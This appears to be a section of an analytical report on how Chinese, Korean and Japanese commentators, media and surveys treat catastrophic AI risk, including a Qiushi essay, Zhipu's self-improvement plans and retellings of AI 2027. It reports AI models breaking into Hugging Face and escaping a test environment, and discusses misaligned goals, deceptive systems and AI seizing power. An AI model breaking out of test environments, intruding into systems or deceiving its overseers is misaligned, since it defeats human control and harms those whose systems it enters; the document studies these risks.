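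A commentary on Qiushi's website on July 24 was more specific, because OpenAI had by then admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), Zhong Yan (钟言) compares the models to a candidate who climbs out of the examination room and searches the teacher's desk for the answers. The commentary also explains Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips because making them is its only goal. Zhong then makes a point that bears directly on Chinese regulation, which is that an AI's actions may be unsafe even if every sentence it produces is safe, since it can combine hundreds of small operations into something its designers never imagined.

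Zhong also reports the views of sceptics, including the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks people project their own behaviour onto machines. But Zhong sides with those who call loss of control a real risk. Zhong blames the United States, arguing that it leaves AI to the market and gives too little attention to safety, and criticises the European Union for regulating so strictly that it holds back innovation. Zhong writes that refusing to develop or use AI is never the answer to the danger.

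### What the Qiushi essay argues

Qiushi published the essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), on November 16, 2026, in its 22nd issue of the year. The essay is signed Qing Yuan (青原), which may be a pen name, and Qiushi gives no post or institution for Qing Yuan.

Qing Yuan begins with four challenges: AI changes so quickly that regulators struggle to keep up, its dangers cross borders, poor countries are falling behind, and societies disagree about ethics. The second includes the passage on catastrophe. After listing forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, Qing Yuan finds it "even more alarming" that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan warns that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发, *zhineng baofa*), AI may develop "goals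 inconsistent with human expectations" (与人类预期不一致的目标), and that major dangers to human survival may even arise.

This one sentence contains much of the argument that Gao and his co-authors made in 2021. Qing Yuan describes misalignment without using *duiqi*, the technical word for alignment. The danger comes from the AI system itself, with no criminal or hostile state involved. Qing Yuan makes the claim about existing models in the present tense but presents the explosion and the threat to survival as possibilities.

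The word *baofa* is ambiguous, since it can describe an eruption or any sudden surge. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". On that reading, Qing Yuan could mean the present boom in AI. The context favours the stronger reading, because an earlier paragraph describes advanced agents that already show signs of continuous "self-evolution" (自我进化) and whose limits ordinary tests can hardly predict. The warning about goals and human survival applies on either reading.

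Qing Yuan does not explain why a system's goals would change during an intelligence explosion, or why people would be unable to stop it. Gao's paper and Zeng's interview are better sources for the reasoning.

The proposals are much less dramatic than the warning:

- Countries should develop and share tools that identify risks, trace software flaws and detect deepfakes, and use AI itself in safety tests and emergency response.
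- Rules should be flexible and leave industry room to experiment, but with safety "red lines" that nobody may cross. Here Qing Yuan repeats Xi's Shanghai passage almost word for word, including the demand for human control.
- Richer countries should help poorer ones with computing power and training.
- Governments should start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust before they take on harder ones.

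The second proposal could address loss of control, but Qing Yuan does not say where the red lines are. A red line against self-copying, for example, would require tests for it and a rule about what happens to a model that fails. The essay mentions neither, nor any way to shut a system down.

The last proposal would leave the gravest danger until near the end. One argument for that order is that governments that distrust each other may find it easier to share flood forecasts than details of their best models. Qing Yuan writes that rivalry has already blocked cooperation on joint risk assessment. But if frontier models are already escaping their constraints, years of confidence-building may be too slow. Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the organisation AI Safety Connect, proposed the reverse order three weeks earlier at a forum in Xiong'an, near Beijing. In The Paper's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*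 (2026), he called for China and the United States to agree first on common limits for loss of control and misuse, starting with ways to detect and respond to incidents.

Miailhe also wanted the two countries to slow the race, but Qing Yuan does not call for this and describes AI as a swift horse that people must learn to ride. The omission fits a saying Sheehan often heard from Chinese policy advisers, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." It also fits the essay's complaint that certain countries use export controls to split the AI supply chain, the same grievance that made Amodei's plan unwelcome in Beijing.

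Qing Yuan also avoids naming any developer. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had got around a British test environment in August, but a foreign reader might take the essay's "signs" of escape to refer to OpenAI's models. The essay does not acknowledge that Chinese companies might build the system it warns about.

### How much authority the essay has

According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan calls the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Both readings are plausible because a text's authority depends on who issued it as well as where it appeared.

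Sheehan's work follows this principle. He gives little weight to norms from one ministry's advisers, more to a statement Xi makes in person, and a great deal to a resolution of the party leadership, which guides economic and social policy for years. An article in a party journal is harder to weigh. Its editors would probably not print a warning they thought the leadership rejected, but printing it does not oblige any ministry to act. The four texts below run roughly from the most authoritative to the least.

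| Text | Who speaks | What it contains on losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Third Plenum resolution, July 2024 | The party leadership collectively | A promise of oversight to ensure AI *anquan* |
| Shanghai speech, July 2026 | Xi Jinping | AI must always remain under human control |
| Qiushi essay, November 2026 | A signed contributor to the party's theory journal | Models show signs of escape; AI's goals may diverge; human survival may be at risk |
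| People's Daily dialogue, January 2026 | An outside expert questioned by the paper's commentator | Failed alignment and loss of control are the core risk, with reasons and experiments |

Less authoritative sources use more explicit language. Sheehan is right that the Qiushi essay is new, because a warning that had come from an expert now appears in the journal's own pages. This does not show that Xi holds the same view. His Shanghai passage is compatible with the essay, but also with the state security minister's September list of six risks, which omitted loss of control.

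On November 27, Qiushi's website reprinted the part of the essay that contains the warning, word for word, which suggests that the sentence was not a mistake. The reprint was titled *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face", 2026). A companion piece, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), contained the proposals. An editor who had received a complaint from above probably wouldn't have published the passage again eleven days later. The reprints also offer some support for the reading that this is the journal's own view. They credit the same two staff members who edited Zhong Yan's July commentary, so the interest may come from a few people at Qiushi.

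The essay may also have been meant to prepare Chinese officials for an agreement with the United States on AI. Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the essay appeared. Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. However, Qing Yuan advised governments to begin with less sensitive subjects, which would be an odd way to prepare officials for guardrails on the most powerful models.

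When the foreign ministry complained of fearmongering in September's quarrel, foreign newspapers could take it to mean that Beijing thought the danger was imaginary. The essay makes that interpretation less likely, whatever its origin, because it appeared in the party's own theory journal two months later and described the danger in terms Amodei might have used.

### What Chinese developers say about self-improvement

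Some Chinese companies are meanwhile trying to build AI that improves itself, the mechanism that could drive an intelligence explosion. On September 12, the day Amodei published his call, Zhipu raised new money on the Hong Kong market. According to QbitAI's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*, it expected to receive about HK$39.3 billion after costs and to spend about 60% of it on its next model, a system it calls "fully self-training", and computing infrastructure. That share also pays for ordinary training and for running models, so Chinese headlines overstated it when they described the whole 60% as a bet on recursive self-improvement.

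Zhipu's filing defines the term fairly precisely. The next GLM model will train in an environment that the previous one built, in a loop with three parts:

1. The model produces its own training data, for instance by playing against other models, with automatic checks and spot checks by people.
2. Agents turn real tasks into exercises, attempt them, and write the programs that check the answers.
3. The model improves the software on which it trains and runs.

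Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie reported progress on the third part on September 17, saying that an agent driven by the company's GLM-5.3 model had done most of the work of adapting a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, to Chinese-made chips. Yicai reported that after two weeks, throughput (the amount of work the system handles in a given time) was 3.2 times its original level. In one case the agent rewrote a program that was repeating the same calculation four times, making it run 1.71 times as fast. In another it cut the overhead of moving data from more than 30% to less than 1%.

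"We are still far from recursive self-improvement, but the smallest loop already exists," Tang wrote (translated from iFeng's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环*, 2026). That seems a fair description. A faster system makes the next round of training cheaper, but it does not by itself make the model more intelligent, and such gains run out. Once moving data takes less than 1% of the effort, speeding it up further saves almost nothing. An intelligence explosion would require models to keep finding better training methods.

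Tang added that people still set the goals, build the feedback and review every high-risk change. These are real safeguards as long as engineers can follow what the agent is doing. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that by November he was calling self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warning that it created new risks for human oversight. Even so, his company is raising billions to build the self-improvement loop and has not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

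Tencent's chief AI scientist is more casual about the subject, calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", jacquesthibs reports. In September, 35 Chinese researchers set out five levels of self-improving AI, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026).

Liu Shengyu is a researcher at DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, has spoken publicly about AGI. Liu writes kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on AI chips, and expected AI to match him within six months to a year. In a blog post translated by Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, he explained that he carried on because other companies would build the same models if he stopped, and "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He feared that a few companies would keep the best AI for themselves, and trusted neither Anthropic nor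 OpenAI to share it. He wanted cheap, open models for everyone, which would spread the benefits of AI but would not make a misaligned model easier to control.

These statements have made an earlier view of Chinese AI outdated. In *Chinese AI*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Concordia AI head Brian Tse described a community less interested in self-improvement or an intelligence explosion than in practical applications. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, recalls that several experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will matter enormously, but Zhipu's filing makes that claim hard to maintain, at least about Zhipu.

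jacquesthibs suggests a narrower version, that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled". ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, to which the companies, on this view, give little thought. If that is correct, it would help to explain how Tang can pursue self-improvement and still rely on human review. Engineers can plausibly check the work of a system about as capable as they are, but they may not understand the work of one far beyond them.

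jacquesthibs acknowledges that the claim is an impression, and the evidence for it is thin. Tang fits the claim by presenting self-improvement as a route to AGI, but Liu does not, since his post considers how people might live beside AI with superhuman abilities. Companies may also have commercial reasons to talk about AGI and not superintelligence. Investors will pay for a machine that does human work, but a prospectus promising a machine beyond human control would alarm both investors and regulators.

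## How the press and online media retold AI 2027 and other extinction warnings

Most people are more likely to encounter the argument about catastrophic AI risk in a news article, video or translated book than in a party journal or a standards committee's framework. AI 2027, a forecast written as a story, and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are American warnings that both depend on AI systems having goals their makers did not intend. This makes them useful for seeing what happens to the argument when it is retold, because a journalist or blogger can easily keep the frightening ending of either and leave out the reasons for it.

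### What happens in AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and four co-authors published AI 2027 in early April 2025. *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026) recounts how an invented American company, OpenBrain, builds an AI called Agent 0 to automate programming and then uses it to develop Agent 1. Each generation helps build the next, so research accelerates through 2027. China lacks computing power and sends its new chips to a single giant data centre, according to a summary copied into *AI2027*, a set of online notes on Scrapbox. Chinese spies also steal an American model. Both countries cut corners on safety to stay in the race, despite signs that their systems are misaligned. The story has two endings. In one, AI kills humanity with a biological weapon. In the other, a small American committee aligns its AI just in time and negotiates a deal with a weaker Chinese superintelligence.

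In January 2026 Kokotajlo said that AI would take longer than he had expected to write software on its own, and TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) gave the new date as 2030. The delay does not refute the mechanism AI 2027 describes, in which AI speeds up AI research, and Anthropic's September report on Claude's share of its research suggests that the first stage has begun.

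### Nine Chinese retellings

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a study written in April 2025, describes how the scenario spread in its first days. The researchers searched news sites, video platforms, forums and blogs, and examined nine items in detail.

| Where it appeared | How the author or contributors presented it | Treatment of China's role | Recorded reach |
|---|---|---|---|
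| The Paper and Sina Finance, news sites | A "doomsday timeline", followed by sceptics' views | Cut from the timeline | Unknown |
| Zhihu, a question-and-answer site | Anything from a serious forecast to "semi-science fiction" | Debated, often as anti-China bias | 155,480 views |
| Bilibili, a video walkthrough | A neutral summary with comparisons to science fiction | Mostly kept | 105 views |
| Bilibili, a subtitled podcast excerpt | The first 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two of the co-authors | Cut | 844 views |
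| Weibo, a social media post | A serious projection | One brief mention of the race | Not given |
| Liu Wei's personal blog | A long analysis that covers only the "race" branch | Kept, with a nickname for China | Not given |
| Juejin, a site for programmers | "A science fiction article" that follows the original closely | Kept, including Taiwan | 24 views |
| Tencent News, a blog post | A thought experiment meant to scare people | Cut, apart from a joke | One like, one comment |
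| Yumiok, a personal blog | A "rigorous projection" | Cut | Not given |

The version on The Paper and Sina Finance probably reached more ordinary news readers than any other. The technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), which wrote it, removed everything about China from the timeline. The last entry, for December 2027, still describes Agent-5 consolidating power while people have only a few months left to control their own future. The headline describes superintelligence taking over the world and people becoming "NPCs", the background characters in a video game. Chinese readers therefore learned that AI might escape human control, but they did not learn from this timeline that rivalry between the US and Chinese governments had helped to cause it.

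Leaving out the rival damages the argument. In AI 2027, each side sees warning signs but carries on because it fears the other. Without the rival, the story is about a reckless company, and stricter rules in one country seem sufficient. The shortened timeline also leaves out the argument about misaligned goals, so it doesn't explain why Agent-5 would want power.

Liu Pangpang, who wrote the Tencent post, kept the claim that humanity's fate depends on solving misalignment. Liu also kept the scenario's figures for how much AI speeds up AI research: 4 times with a superhuman programmer, 100 times with a superhuman remote worker and 2,000 times with superintelligence. At those rates, a year of ordinary progress would take three months, then less than four days, then about four and a half hours, which is why people in the scenario have so little time to correct a mistake. Liu called the whole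 scenario scare-mongering but worth reading.

The most faithful short version, a Juejin post labelled "science fiction", described the race, the theft of the model, the misaligned systems and both endings. The researchers think the label allowed its author to discuss politically sensitive subjects. If so, it should not be counted as a dismissal. On Zhihu, by contrast, some contributors rejected the forecast as "semi-science fiction" and suspected that it was meant to influence American policy. Others questioned its assumptions about how hard alignment is, or took it more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had been accurate. Many objected to China's role as the villain, much as Beijing would object to Amodei's essay seventeen months later.

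### What the Chinese study can support

The researchers concluded that most of the cuts were probably self-censorship. People in China could open the AI 2027 website without special software, even though the scenario describes a democratic revolution in China, a possible coup against the Communist Party, and Chinese AI systems that betray the party. The researchers suggest that censors concentrate on material that might mobilise large numbers of people, while individual writers cut whatever might get their accounts closed. They could not tell whether a writer, an editor or an official had made a particular cut.

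The podcast excerpt consists of the interview's first four sections in order and stops before the sections on China and misalignment. The researchers interpret this as the uploader's wish to avoid those topics, but someone who simply translated the opening of a long interview would have produced the same video.

They also found low engagement "across the board", but the Zhihu thread contradicts this. That thread accounts for more than 99% of the views recorded in the table, and nobody outside the two news sites knows how many people read the most prominent article. Several authors gave the original's length as 76 pages when it was 71, so they had probably copied from one another. The nine items may therefore represent fewer than nine independent readings of the original.

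The sample covers only the first few days, and later coverage may have been different. A close reading of nine items can show how writers changed a story, but not how common each change was. One reader commented under the study that they had summarised the scenario for Business Weekly in Taiwan on April 24. Another wanted the same analysis of American media, which would be useful because bloggers everywhere shorten long reports and most blog posts find few readers. A proper comparison of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean press would require the same kind of sample from each country and a count of how often articles link AI to extinction, crime or jobs.

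The researchers proposed watching for three changes that would suggest Beijing had begun to treat AGI as a national security matter: more consistent blocking of foreign forecasts, tighter control of domestic discussion, and official messages about China's AI abilities. By November 2026, a state security minister and a party journal had both published warnings about advanced AI. These warnings are more about dangers than abilities, so they fit the third change only loosely, and they are not evidence of the other two.

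### Two commentaries in one Chinese newspaper

China Daily published two very different articles on AI risk within five months. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), Dong, a researcher at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, treats defining the risk as a contest for power. In *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi argues that superintelligence itself is the danger.

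Dong asks why scientists and officials agree at one conference after another that AI might threaten survival, then return to competing instead of uniting against the threat. Dong argues that nobody can yet prove which AI risk is the greatest, so governments and companies choose definitions that suit them. Americans who warn of existential risk from frontier models present Silicon Valley companies as both sources of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Europe stresses ethics, where it can use its experience of regulating data. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. Dong writes that OpenAI and Anthropic likewise emphasise the safety problems on which they claim expertise.

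This recasts the warning, but Dong does not deny the danger and still wants technical research and emergency plans. It also anticipated the September 2026 quarrel over Amodei's essay, which paired the warning with a plan to preserve America's lead.

But a claim can serve someone's interests and still be true. Dong's puzzle also has a simpler explanation. Each government may fear the danger and still race because it doesn't trust the other to stop. Dong's own comparison with climate change lends some support to this. By Dong's account, the evidence on climate is measurable and the scientific consensus is solid, yet governments have been slow to cooperate on that too.

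Dong's remedy is "competitive governance laboratories", in which countries try out different rules and learn from the results. This is poorly suited to an AI system that escapes from one country and spreads to others, because the weakest rules would put everyone at risk and there may be no chance to correct them. It would work well for biased hiring software, because a country that chooses badly harms mainly its own people and can change its law.

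Zeng's article, published on February 13, 2026, consists of excerpts from an interview with Peng Fei of People's Daily, whose January dialogue with Zeng covered many of the same points. Zeng distinguishes AGI, which he regards as a tool, from superintelligence, which he thinks would resemble a living being whose thoughts people could not follow. He repeats his January warning about small errors in a superintelligence's goals, and wants developers to put safety first even when doing so reduces what a model can do.

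Zeng divides the work into two parts. Developers can deal with false information and leaks of private data by repeatedly attacking a model, strengthening it and testing it again. Aligning superintelligence is harder, and he expects the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to fail. In that method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train it to give more of the kind people prefer. Zeng does not explain why it would fail, but the standard reason is that the method depends on people being able to judge the answers. People who can choose the better of two summaries may not be able to tell which of two plans by a far more intelligent system hides a danger.

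The weak point in Zeng's argument is his alternative. He hopes that superintelligence will develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself, so that it behaves well without rules imposed by people. He does not explain how developers would bring this about, or how they would check that it had happened when a deceptive system could imitate empathy. A truly moral system might also refuse orders it considered wrong, which would be hard to reconcile with Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control. Zeng also relies on the idea that superintelligence may become self-aware, though the argument about misaligned goals does not depend on it.

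China Daily's English excerpts keep the argument about misaligned goals but give less evidence for it than People's Daily did. They leave out the experiments on deceptive models that Zeng had cited in January. They also omit Peng's objection about earlier technologies, though they keep part of Zeng's reply.

Both articles carry limited official weight, and China Daily stated that the interview did not necessarily represent its views. Still, the state newspaper printed Zeng's conclusion that it is "better to slow down a bit." Zeng, a Chinese scientist, was calling for caution without asking China to accept a permanent American lead. Seven months after the interview appeared, China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei by complaining about fearmongering.

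### South Korea: Yudkowsky in person, and doom as a lifestyle story

According to its publisher, the central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is that sufficiently intelligent AIs "will develop goals of their own" that bring them into conflict with people. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, and Soares leads it.

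Korean reporters heard the argument directly on November 4, 2026, when Yudkowsky met them in Seoul before speaking at a forum run by the broadcaster SBS. Kim Mi-jung's *AI 시대 인간 주도권 지키려면* (김, 2026) reported his argument accurately for ZDNet Korea. Yudkowsky said that people should not see AI only as something terrorists or hostile states might misuse, because keeping such users out would not stop AI itself from escaping control. He argued that getting a model to help biologists but refuse to help someone build a biological weapon does not guarantee that people can make an AI more intelligent than all of humanity act as they intend. He wanted development of superintelligence to stop because alignment research had not advanced far enough.

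Yudkowsky also asked South Korea to consider using its memory chips to help end the race for AI, in which Korean officials usually treat chips as a strength. He argued that no company or country will stop alone while rivals continue, so he called for an international agreement. As a leading supplier of the advanced memory chips that AI needs, South Korea could then limit its exports to help enforce the agreement.

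Philipp Koralus, an Oxford philosopher who appeared alongside Yudkowsky, objected that a body able to monitor and block AI development worldwide would need enormous power, and that it was unclear who would supervise it. Enforcing a ban could therefore produce an authoritarian system. This is a serious risk, and Kim reports no answer to it from Yudkowsky. Koralus's own proposal deals with a different problem, that people may rely too much on an obedient AI. He wants AI to ask users about options they have missed and to act as a "cognitive firewall" between them and outside services, so that they keep making their own decisions. That could protect them, but it assumes the AI is obedient. Kim's article presents the two men as offering rival ways to preserve human initiative, which makes their disagreement look more direct than it was.

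Other Korean outlets covered the argument more briefly. Chae (채, 2026), in *인류가 'AI' 때문에 멸종한다면*, retold a BBC article for the site Wikitree and listed three ways AI might cause extinction: attacks on infrastructure, the release of biological weapons, and an AI so fixed on a mistaken goal that it wipes people out as a side effect. Chae describes the third, a case of misalignment, as an accident.

The online outlet AI Post covered the subject through stories about how people live. The headline of Jin (진, 2026), *10년 뒤 멸망하니 적금 깨고, 암 걸려도 AI가 고쳐준다며 줄담배*, describes people who cash in their savings because they expect the world to end in ten years, or chain-smoke because they think AI will cure cancer. A photograph of Soares appears under a heading about a "doomsayer" who gave up preparing for old age. The introduction sets extreme fear beside extreme optimism and calls for a calm look at threats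 that already exist. This framing encourages readers to judge the warning by the odd behaviour of people who believe it, which has no bearing on whether a misaligned system would resist correction.

In December, Yu's *18세라면 대학 안 간다* (유, 2026), also for AI Post, led with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's view that an 18-year-old should skip university. In the summary, his doubts about controlling superintelligence appear between advice on building a personal brand and a tip to verify what AI says.

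The clearest dismissal in the Korean coverage also came from an American, the Stanford computer scientist Andrew Ng. ZDNet Korea's *앤드류 응 "AI 멸종론은 공상과학"* (2026) reported his view that extinction scenarios are close to science fiction, that the industry stirs up fear, and that people should concentrate on realistic cybersecurity risks. The article appeared on September 18, about two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The break-in was a real cybersecurity problem caused by misalignment, so Ng's two categories overlap.

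A former Korean science minister, Choi Ki-young, raised the risk of losing control of AI at a Seoul conference in October. Park Ji-eun's *최기영이 꺼낸 '콘택트'* (박, 2026) reports that Choi wanted the country to prepare for AI that surpasses people and escapes their control. Choi ended with a line from the film *Contact*, which Amodei had also quoted, asking how a civilisation survives its technological adolescence without destroying itself. Choi gave the danger only a sentence, and most of the speech was about other things. Choi pointed out that American companies use 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs to develop a model and Korean ones only 1,000 to 2,000, and called for larger data centres, more engineers and a fairer distribution of AI's profits. To address loss of control, Choi proposed a research hub that would combine technical work with philosophy, but no tests or limits for AI systems.

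### Japan: a translated book and its rivals

AI 2027 reached Japanese programmers within about a week. *AI 2027 Forecast Explained* (Usagi-san, 2025) introduced it on the developer site Zenn in the voice of a friendly rabbit and linked to separate posts on the "race" and "slowdown" endings. Readers who followed both links would learn that the original includes a way to avoid extinction, while Liu Wei's readers in China would not.

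Hayakawa published the Japanese edition of Yudkowsky and Soares's book as 『超知能AIをつくれば人類は絶滅する』 ("If we build superintelligent AI, humanity will go extinct"), which keeps the conditional form of the English title.

*AIは本当に危険？* (Mizutani [水谷], 2026) describes the book's effect on Mizutani Kyohei, a former technical consultant at Google who now works at an AI start-up. Mizutani had thought that talk of extinction sounded like a conspiracy theory, but after reading the book was shocked to find no direct answer to it and began to read more widely. At the end of October 2026, Mizutani posted long reflections on X about the future of AI, intended mainly for family. By December 3, the post had more than 2.1 million impressions.

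Impressions count how often a post appears on a screen, so far fewer than 2.1 million people may have read it. Mizutani also suspects that a recent series of cyberattacks had already made people nervous. Being unable to refute a book is a reason to take it seriously, but it doesn't make the book correct. One possible reply is Thorstad's objection that power can be useful to an agent without the agent seeking it. Some younger readers told Mizutani that the post had made them anxious about the future, and Mizutani responded by recommending five books for thinking about the problem without panic or complacency.

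Another Japanese publisher, Kodansha, promotes a book with the opposite view in *超知能は人類を滅亡させない* ("Superintelligence will not destroy humanity", 2026). The blurb rejects the idea that "superintelligent AI will drive humanity extinct", which is so close to the Hayakawa title that it is probably a reply. It proposes redesigning civilisation so that people and AGI can live together, and lists Japan's strategy and policy among the book's subjects. The blurb doesn't explain why misaligned systems would be harmless, though the book may.

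In *「AIで人類滅亡？ そんなバカな」と思っている人へ*, Kodansha also recommends a different book on AGI to people who think extinction by AI is nonsense, and tells them that the next ten years will decide humanity's future.

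## What surveys show about public and expert concern

Surveys are better evidence of how many people in Japan share the fears in Mizutani's post than the post's reach is, because pollsters put the same question to a cross-section of the public. In the large international surveys, pollsters ask whether AI makes people nervous or excited, whether it does more good than harm, and whether governments should regulate it. They rarely ask whether AI could escape human control or cause extinction, and people who are nervous about AI may have neither danger in mind.

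### The main surveys

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) covers all three countries in the most detail. The University of Melbourne researchers worked with the accounting firm KPMG and surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries through online panels, about 1,000 per country. According to CSR Egypt, the survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025. That was about 18 months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

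The American polling organisation Pew Research Center interviewed nationally representative samples in Japan and South Korea by phone in early 2025 for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). Pew did not survey China. The market research company Ipsos covers all three countries in its yearly AI Monitor.

In the table, the first row comes from Pew and the others from Gillespie and colleagues.

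| Measure | China | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally concerned and excited about AI | Not surveyed | 55% | 61% |
| Benefits of AI outweigh the risks | 69% | 41% | 49% |
| Average concern about risks, out of 5 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Average trust in AI systems, out of 7 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Average worry about AI, 2022 and then 2024 | 2.6, 2.4 | 2.8, 3.1 | 2.8, 3.0 |
| AI regulation is needed | At least 57% | At least 57% | At least 57% |
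| Current laws and safeguards are adequate | 69% | 23% | 37% |
| Aware of any law or policy on AI in their country | 49% | Under 17% | Under 17% |

### Nervous, excited or both

South Korea's rank for concern about AI varies greatly with the question asked. In Pew's survey, only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, the lowest share in 25 countries, compared with 50% of Americans, the joint highest. When Gillespie and colleagues asked about specific risks, however, South Koreans averaged 3.5 out of 5, in the upper half of the 47 countries and slightly above Americans at 3.4. S&P Global (2026) found that two-thirds of internet users in South Korea thought AI might replace their jobs, compared with about half in the United States and China.

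Pew's wording probably explains much of the difference. Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, and 61% of South Koreans felt both equally, according to New Space Economy's *What Does the World Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Someone who is very worried and very excited gives the same answer as someone who feels little of either. Including the 16% who were mainly concerned, 77% of South Koreans were at least as concerned as excited.

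Ipsos avoids this problem by asking about excitement and nervousness separately. Ipsos (2026) found that AI excited 83% of people in China and 74% in South Korea. In India, 79% were excited and 63% were nervous, so at least 42% must have been both. High excitement therefore doesn't rule out widespread worry. Ipsos did find people in India and Thailand much more nervous than people in China or South Korea, so the calm in China and South Korea is probably not just due to Pew's wording.

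Japanese public opinion about AI would be better described as unenthusiastic than as pessimistic, despite the country's reputation. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* calls it strikingly pessimistic and looks for causes in the economy, low trust in authorities and low use of AI. But in the study by Gillespie and colleagues, Japan tied with China for the lowest average concern about risks. Far fewer people in Japan than in China, however, thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) compares agreement with eight statements about AI, covering both nervousness and excitement, in more than 30 countries. It notes that agreement in Japan was consistently among the lowest.

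Gillespie and colleagues repeated some of their 2022 questions in 17 countries. Average worry about AI had risen in 16 of them, including Japan and South Korea, and fallen slightly in China.

People mostly name ordinary harms when asked what worries them about AI. In China, job loss was the greatest concern or tied for greatest. In Japan and South Korea, the greatest concern was either cyberattacks or the loss of human contact. Pew's newest survey focused on the economy. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reported pessimism about jobs and inequality across 37 countries. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reported that people in high-income countries were more likely to expect job losses than people in middle-income countries.

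### Wanting rules

In the study by Gillespie and colleagues, 70% of respondents agreed that AI regulation is needed, and India was the only country without a majority in favor. At least 60% in every country also wanted international laws, so most people in China, Japan and South Korea support the kind of cooperation their governments discuss at summits.

Satisfaction with existing rules varies much more. In China 69% of respondents thought current laws and safeguards were adequate, but in Japan only 23% did, which tied with Finland and New Zealand for the lowest share. Half of Japanese respondents disagreed, and 27% were neutral. Japan therefore tied for the lowest concern about AI's risks and also for the lowest confidence in its safeguards. These results are compatible, because people can have little fear of AI and still think its safeguards are inadequate.

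Most people were judging AI rules they knew little about. Fewer than 17% in Japan and South Korea were aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI, even though South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act during the survey period. Awareness was highest in China, at 49%. Since 69% of Chinese respondents thought the safeguards adequate, roughly a fifth or more must have approved of them without knowing of any such rules.

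Across 25 countries surveyed by Pew, a median of 55% of people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, according to Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*. This trust is distinct from support for stricter rules, since a person might want strict rules but doubt that the government could write them, or trust the government and see no need for new ones.

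None of these answers shows that people want protection from a catastrophe. Someone who only wants labels on deepfakes would also agree that AI regulation is needed. In the study by Gillespie and colleagues, 87% of people wanted laws and fact-checking against AI-generated misinformation.

Older Chinese polls show that people can support regulating AI without supporting a slowdown. In about 2024, researchers surveyed 1,028 students at Peking University and Tsinghua University for *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. Of these students, 85.3% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, while 80% expected AI to do more good than harm. The researchers also cited an earlier Chinese poll on the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Only 5.65% of participants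 in that poll supported a pause on all research into large models, but 90.81% wanted a compulsory framework for ethics, safety and governance for large models used in social services. Most of the people in these polls could easily have agreed with both Xi's call for human control and Beijing's rejection of Amodei's plan.

### Escape from control and extinction

Gillespie and colleagues asked about 13 risks, from cyberattacks and inaccurate results to environmental damage, but not about extinction or loss of control. The closest was "system failure", which describes a breakdown rather than misalignment. The question about benefits and risks begins "For you personally", so a Chinese office worker who finds AI useful could truthfully answer that the benefits outweigh the risks and still fear for humanity.

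Some pollsters do ask about catastrophic AI risk directly. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a catalogue of survey questions, lists 12 questions about concern over superintelligence and loss of control, with average agreement of 61.6%, and 13 about concern over extinction or catastrophe, with average agreement of 49.2%. Each set covers ten countries. Average agreement is 28.2% for a smaller set of questions, from two countries, on whether people perceive a risk of extinction. The choice of countries may explain part of this gap, but it also makes sense that more people would be concerned about a disaster than would expect one.

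We found no polls of the general public in China, Japan or South Korea with direct questions about whether AI will cause extinction, whether people will lose control of it, or whether governments should ban superintelligence. We may have missed one, especially in Korean, because all our evidence for South Korea comes from international surveys.

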